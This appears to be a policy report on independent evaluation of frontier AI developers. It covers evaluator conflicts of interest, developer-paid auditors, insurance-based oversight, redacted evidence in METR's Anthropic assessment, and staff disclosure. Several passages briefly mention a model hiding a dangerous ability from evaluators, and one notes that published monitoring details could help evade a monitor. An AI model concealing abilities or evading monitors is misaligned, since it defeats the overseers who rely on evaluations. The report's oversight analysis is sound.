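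During METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one of METR's assessors was discussing a job with the company. METR still answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. That was literally correct, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed a conflict that most people would want to know about. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this example.

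Bak-Coleman also notes that the standard requires an evaluator to disclose any stake held by a competitor of the developer it assesses, but doesn't expressly forbid that competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now examines OpenAI's models. Nothing public suggests Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a competitor that did control an evaluator could make its assessment of a rival harsher or learn the rival's secrets.

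Most of these gaps would be easy to close. An overseer can ask each evaluator to list any jobs, consulting work, job offers and investments from the past four years that involve the developer or its competitors.

### METR's ties to the companies it evaluates

METR has done more of this work than anyone else, and critics argue that it is too close to the companies. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to follow accountants' independence rules. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client would generally have a conflict of interest.

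Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small, and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

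METR accepts no money from frontier AI companies, but it does accept free use of their models, which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars. This is a weaker temptation than cash because METR can't pay salaries with it, but METR would struggle to do its research without it. The more serious dependence is on access, which Anthropic can withdraw.

Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which had received money from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects the donors expected METR to get this money, but acknowledges he can't prove it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds similar links across the Forum's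 members and asks how people would react if a charity with ties to BP and Shell funded those companies' evaluators.

These ties don't show that METR has softened any finding. METR has published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic, including that one of Anthropic's reports did not adequately support its conclusion. But readers can see only what METR published, not whether an evaluator chose not to press a question because it would have embarrassed a friend.

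METR's conflict policy asks staff to write down the full details of any conflict and consider whether an outsider who read them would trust the assessment much less. The test is sensible, but its weakness is that METR applies it to itself. Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to review METR's conflicts publicly, which would cost little compared with the assessments.

A strict ban on anyone with recent ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. A compromise from cardiology might suit AI. Under the rules Bak-Coleman cites for writing heart treatment guidelines, an expert with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, a former Anthropic employee at METR could help colleagues find and interpret records, while others decide on the conclusions.

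### Hiring a commercial firm

Large commercial firms can supply far more people than METR, which Gyges says has about 35 employees. On September 18, 2026, the same day as the Forum's letter, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years.

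Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said the money should come from a shared pool or the government, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the Forum's letter rules out.

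Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture over five years, that would be about 0.3% of the firm's revenue for the period, so Accenture could afford to lose the contract more easily than a small evaluator.

An auditor's large size only partly protects its independence from a client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. This was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet Andersen still approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. The people who managed Enron's account depended on it much more than the whole firm did. An overseer should therefore ask how much of Faculty's revenue comes from Anthropic, and whether the managers who oversee the evaluation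 also earn anything from selling services built on Claude.

Commercial firms may also define the work differently. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many AI evaluations focus on performance and miss important questions, such as how often a model creates security flaws in software. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, which should help it find failures in ordinary use, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't show whether Accenture's staff can detect a model that is hiding an ability.

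Future laws may make it normal for developers to pay their auditors directly. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that Illinois's frontier AI law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 1, 2028, and publish summaries. California's planned registry will exclude auditors whose interests impair their independence, but developers will still pick their own auditors in both states.

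### Insurers in place of hired auditors

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes instead that the law require frontier developers to carry insurance against harm to other people. The insurer would assess the risk or hire someone to do it. The Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a fellow, has republished the essay.

The proposal tries to make leniency expensive for the insurer. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 billion in harm. Its insurer must charge $100 million a year to cover the expected losses. If the insurer's assessors underestimate the chance at 1%, it will charge about $50 million and lose an average of $50 million a year. An auditor who made the same mistake would keep the fee, and the developer would probably hire them again.

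Weil's main example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Fire insurers, who paid when buildings burned down and wanted accurate information about electricity, backed its founding in 1894. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this still works because buyers are usually the people a faulty product would hurt, so they demand safe ones. But a cyberattack by an AI agent may harm people who never bought anything from the agent's developer. Car insurance is a closer comparison, because insurers pay for harm to others and fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid pedestrians.

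Weil's proposal would also make the government's job easier. The government would set a minimum amount of insurance and check that insurers can pay, whereas under other proposals, including the FRONTIER Act before Congress, it licenses private verifiers and must work out which are too lenient. But choosing the minimum would still require some idea of how much harm a developer could do.

The first difficulty is that an insurer may not find out for years that it charged too little. If the yearly risk of a claim is 2%, there is an 82% chance of no claim in ten years. In the meantime, a careless insurer could undercut careful ones and win their customers. Weil is right that underpricing eventually costs an insurer money, but frontier AI changes much faster than those losses appear.

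Insurance also works poorly for the largest dangers, as Weil acknowledges. A catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year, and the premium would reflect 1% of the expected cost.

Weil offers several partial answers. Insurers would have to disclose their assessments and be liable for false ones, and the government would monitor the extreme risks. Every frontier developer could share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do. Courts could award heavy damages after a near miss. Weil adds that many precautions, such as stronger containment during tests, reduce both kinds of risk. This argument is persuasive for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but less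 so for a model that hides a dangerous ability and causes no small claims first.

Similar kinds of insurance have a mixed record. Weil notes that insurers covered the first satellites and nuclear reactors without a history of losses, and that boiler insurers built their own inspection systems. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification methods that would have let insurers limit risk as well as price it. An AI insurer could likewise charge a high premium without inspecting anything.

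Insurers may not want the job either. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked the authorities for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, and another insurer called the technology too much of a "black box". Compulsory insurance would create demand, but it could not force a cautious insurer to sell cover at a price developers can afford. Weil would accept that a developer might have to slow down if it couldn't pay.

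Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work unless courts hold developers liable. If victims can't win a case, the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to examine the developer closely. Where developers are liable, an insurer that covers many of them may have a stronger reason to invest in safety than any one developer does. The Institute for Law & AI makes this argument by analogy with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street gains from that while the homeowner doesn't.

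### Choosing an arrangement

| Who chooses and who pays | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Quick to arrange, and the company creating the risk bears the cost | The auditor wants the next contract, and the developer can shop around |
| Developer chooses, donors pay | An unwelcome finding costs the evaluator no fee | The developer can withdraw access, and donors may have stakes of their own |
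| An outside body assigns, developers pay into a pool | Worked in Gujarat together with spot checks | Needs enough competent auditors and a regulator that acts on their reports |
| Government does the work | Can have legal powers and needs no fee from the developer | Few staff, and findings may stay secret |
| Buyer chooses and pays | The buyer wants to know the truth | Other buyers benefit without paying, and the vendor may refuse access |
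| Insurer chooses and pays | The insurer loses money if it is too lenient | Slow to learn from rare losses, and weak on catastrophes |

A funding pool with assigned auditors is the option with the best evidence, and Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government funding. Developers could start a pool without waiting for a law. They would pay in advance according to their size, and a body they don't control would choose evaluators from a list and guarantee their funding for several years. With so few qualified organisations, the body might have to match evaluators to developers by expertise instead of at random. That would give less protection than random assignment, but the developer still couldn't dismiss an evaluator to get a better report.

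A smaller buyer can copy much of the Gujarat package in a contract. The pharmacy chain could name four auditors it considers competent and draw one at random. The developer would pay a fixed fee into an account before the work starts, and the auditor would receive it whatever the result. If the auditor grades 50 batches of the assistant's conversations, the chain could have a second firm regrade ten, chosen at random after the auditor has submitted its grades. If the auditor had invented the results for ten batches, the second firm would have a 92% chance of regrading at least one of them.

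## Reaching a verdict when evidence is withheld

Even an auditor that the developer neither chose nor pays may have to keep some of its evidence secret. An overseer then has to decide how far to rely on a conclusion it can't check. On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, after Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

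### How METR estimated the speed-up

From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

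METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included unreleased models. Brinsa explains that METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

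The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic had also made fairly slow progress before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger than it was.

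Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The estimate applies only to tasks with clear instructions and an answer that someone can grade. A reader who saw only the one-sentence summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) would have missed that limit.

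METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, and other factors, such as hiring, contributed the rest.

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't contradict the much lower estimate of a twofold speedup. If AI makes people 12 times faster at 55% of their work, and the other 45% (such as waiting for training runs) takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time.

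### What readers could not see

METR had the right to disclose redactions, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more ability from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public report still includes the benchmark trend, researchers' comments and the staff polls. METR says it described every redaction important to its conclusions in the table or the text, though some were hard to describe without revealing the withheld information.

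This helps readers see which conclusions they can check. Anyone can challenge the benchmark analysis behind the estimate of two. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is only slightly narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 from its alternative analyses. The two ranges don't measure quite the same thing, but the withheld evidence doesn't seem to have reduced METR's uncertainty much.

Readers can check far less of what METR concluded about the future. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has to rely almost entirely on METR's word. A regulator deciding how quickly to act would probably care more about the next year than the last one.

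Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it was free to publish. That is plausible, since he also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and something changed their minds. But the scores of the unreleased models, which METR was able to discuss, might have been enough to change them.

METR could not answer one question even privately, because Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through. The check would have covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed this, so an overseer knows not to treat any claim Anthropic makes about that division as independently verified.

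### What the publication terms let a reader infer

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* when the embedded arrangement began. If it could, readers would have to wonder whether it had allowed only the reassuring ones to appear. Anthropic can still require redactions of what EconoTimes calls "certain sensitive findings", but for the November assessment it could remove any non-public information, and it removed a lot. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR.

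OpenAI can redact confidential information from its assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Some of its terms vary by assessor.

| Term | Where it applies | What a reader can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redactions but no veto | METR at Anthropic | The published conclusion is METR's own | How strongly the hidden evidence supports it |
| No redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI has to give some other reason for each redaction | Whether a detail was secret, embarrassing or both |
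| No public results on internal-only models | Transluce at OpenAI | A clean report applies only to released models | Whether Transluce found problems in the others |
| Requests for delay | OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI may have fixed a fault before the public hears of it | Whether recent silence means there were no findings |
| OpenAI must confirm what staff said | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Any published staff account has OpenAI's confirmation or independent support | What else the staff said |

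The restriction on internal models is the most serious of these, since a model can do harm before its release. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but it will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. An overseer with legal powers could ask for those findings, and an overseer without such powers could ask the committee whether it required any changes after reading them.

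*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a set of principles from September in which OpenAI asks for time to fix problems. The request is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, and security researchers often allow 90 days. However, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after about two months, so a 90-day delay could mean that the public learns of a fault only after the model has been replaced. Every report should give the date the assessor told the company about each finding.

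If OpenAI declines to confirm an employee's statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. One refusal doesn't reveal much, but if OpenAI refused 12 requests out of 20, a reader would have good reason to worry. Apollo should therefore publish how many requests it made and how many OpenAI refused.

### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

In September 2026 Ajeya Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. There is no settled standard to audit against, so readers who see only a verdict have to trust the evaluator's judgement on open scientific questions. Cotra accepts that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants readers to be able to judge for themselves what the evidence means.

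She also thinks publication is necessary for developing a standard. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately with competitors, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail to copy. Outside scientists could contribute too. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain from fast development than company employees do.

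Cotra's argument about judging the evaluators themselves is the most useful one for an overseer. A careless or overly friendly evaluator can write the same one-page verdict as a good one, and only the evidence and methods would show the difference. Cotra wrote that a careful reader of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack could interpret it about as well as she could. Outsiders could not do the same with the assessment of Anthropic that METR published six weeks later.

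METR might not have got such deep access if it had insisted on publishing everything. Accepting little publication in exchange for deep access may be worthwhile for a plain fact, such as whether a filter was on, because a reader only has to believe that the evaluator looked. It is less worthwhile for the speed-up, because even the researchers who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

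### The developers' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic has also said that some safety information could help malicious actors.

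The worry about rivals is partly a safety argument. If faster progress is dangerous, publishing a way to speed up research could harm everyone. That is a strong reason to withhold a training method but a weaker one to withhold a forecast or the size of a bottleneck, although a rival can learn even from a number which approach is worth trying. The argument hardly applies to how a company monitors its agents, which Cotra wants competitors to copy, but a company can object that publishing the details would help someone evade the monitor.

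METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An overseer should therefore not treat METR's mild wording as evidence that all the redactions were necessary.

A developer has options between publishing a document and hiding it. Anthropic could publish a range instead of an exact figure, or release the figure after six months. It could also show the redacted evidence to a second evaluator, who would publish only whether they agreed with METR and, if not, why. A company can also change its mind about what is too sensitive to release. Mowshowitz notes in his post on OpenAI's evaluators that OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text.

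### What staff can tell an overseer

Employees can sometimes reveal what a redacted report leaves out, but only if they feel free to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

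OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had described the problem as the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

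Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. Outsiders can't decide between them because they don't have the messages or the exact policy.

An overseer can see how the dispute could affect later evidence without settling it. Suppose ten employees know about a serious problem and each has a 20% chance of telling an evaluator. If they decide independently, the evaluator has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If the dismissals make people more cautious and each person's chance of telling falls to 5%, the evaluator's chance of hearing falls to 40%. Hearing nothing from staff would then be much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

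OpenAI's terms for its embedded assessors, announced five weeks after the dismissals, did little to solve this. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. An overseer can ask OpenAI for its written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator, and for a promise not to discipline anyone for answering an approved evaluator's questions. It can also contact former employees, though they may still have confidentiality agreements, and some may have a grievance.

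### Four possible verdicts

An overseer should begin by listing the claims its decision depends on and noting who has checked each one. Some claims will be supported by published evidence. A reviewer may have confirmed others from evidence it can't publish, and the rest will rely on the developer's word alone. For each piece of missing evidence, the overseer can then ask whether the worst thing it could plausibly contain would change the decision.

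Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 of the pharmacy assistant's conversations, and the developer redacts the results for the 2,000 about sleeping pills. The auditor found no dangerous answers in the other 8,000, so the rate there is probably below one in 2,700. If one in 100 of the sleeping pill answers was dangerous, the overall rate would be at least one in 500. The redacted results could therefore change the decision, however good the published ones are. The pharmacy chain could still use the assistant if it blocked questions about sleeping pills until it saw the redacted results.

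| Verdict | When it is appropriate | Who could enforce it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Someone other than the developer has checked the important claims, and no gap could change the decision | Nobody needs to; a buyer can sign the contract |
| Accept with conditions and an expiry date | The gaps affect only some uses, or the evidence will soon be out of date | A buyer by contract; a developer's leadership; the European Commission, which can order a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model |
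| Return for more evidence | A gap could change the decision and the developer could fill it | A buyer by refusing to pay; the Commission, with fines for refusal; Congress by subpoena |
| Reject | The evidence points to unacceptable danger, or the developer will not fill an important gap | A buyer by walking away; OpenAI's board committee by delaying a launch; the Commission by ordering a withdrawal or recall |

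METR and the other voluntary evaluators can only recommend these verdicts. In the United States, where no regulator has to approve a release, Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's report, which would give Congress the redacted material without requiring a new law.

Returning a safety case has little effect if the model stays in use while the developer looks for more evidence. The overseer should set a deadline, state what restrictions apply until then, and treat a missed deadline as a rejection.

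Conditional acceptance also needs a rule for deciding when a precaution is worthwhile. A precaution that costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if a threshold has been crossed is worth requiring when the chance of a crossing is above 10%. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. A later estimate of about a twofold increase, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, makes it hard to put the chance of a doubling below 10%. The overseer should therefore require the precautions without waiting for a more exact figure.

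The same overseer could accept METR's estimate for planning purposes but send back the claim about bottlenecks and ask Anthropic to let a second evaluator read the evidence. The acceptance should expire when Anthropic gives most of its employees a substantially better model, because that model could change the pace of research before the public hears of it. A fixed expiry date is also useful, because if the pace of progress has doubled, a six-month-old assessment is as out of date as a year-old one would have been before.

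### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to bank examiners, but as Gyges pointed out, the company can revoke METR's authority.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners at the largest national banks. The examiners can by law examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. Banks pay for this supervision through fees the regulator sets, but a bank can't dismiss an examiner or refuse a request just because it is inconvenient. It can sometimes change its regulator by changing its type of licence, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007, but it can't operate without a regulator.

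METR has none of these powers, but it can tell the public much more than bank examiners can. Examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, and the banks are not allowed to publish them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, and its depositors did not know this. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published the number afterwards and concluded that its own staff had not acted forcefully enough.

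Permanent access and legal powers don't guarantee that an examiner will act in time, and secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to notice the delay. The European Commission has the powers over AI developers that come closest to a bank examiner's, but it has not yet evaluated a model and has no examiners permanently stationed at a developer. A law could give examiners access that the developer can't revoke, as well as the right METR has to publish its conclusions and disclose what the company removed.
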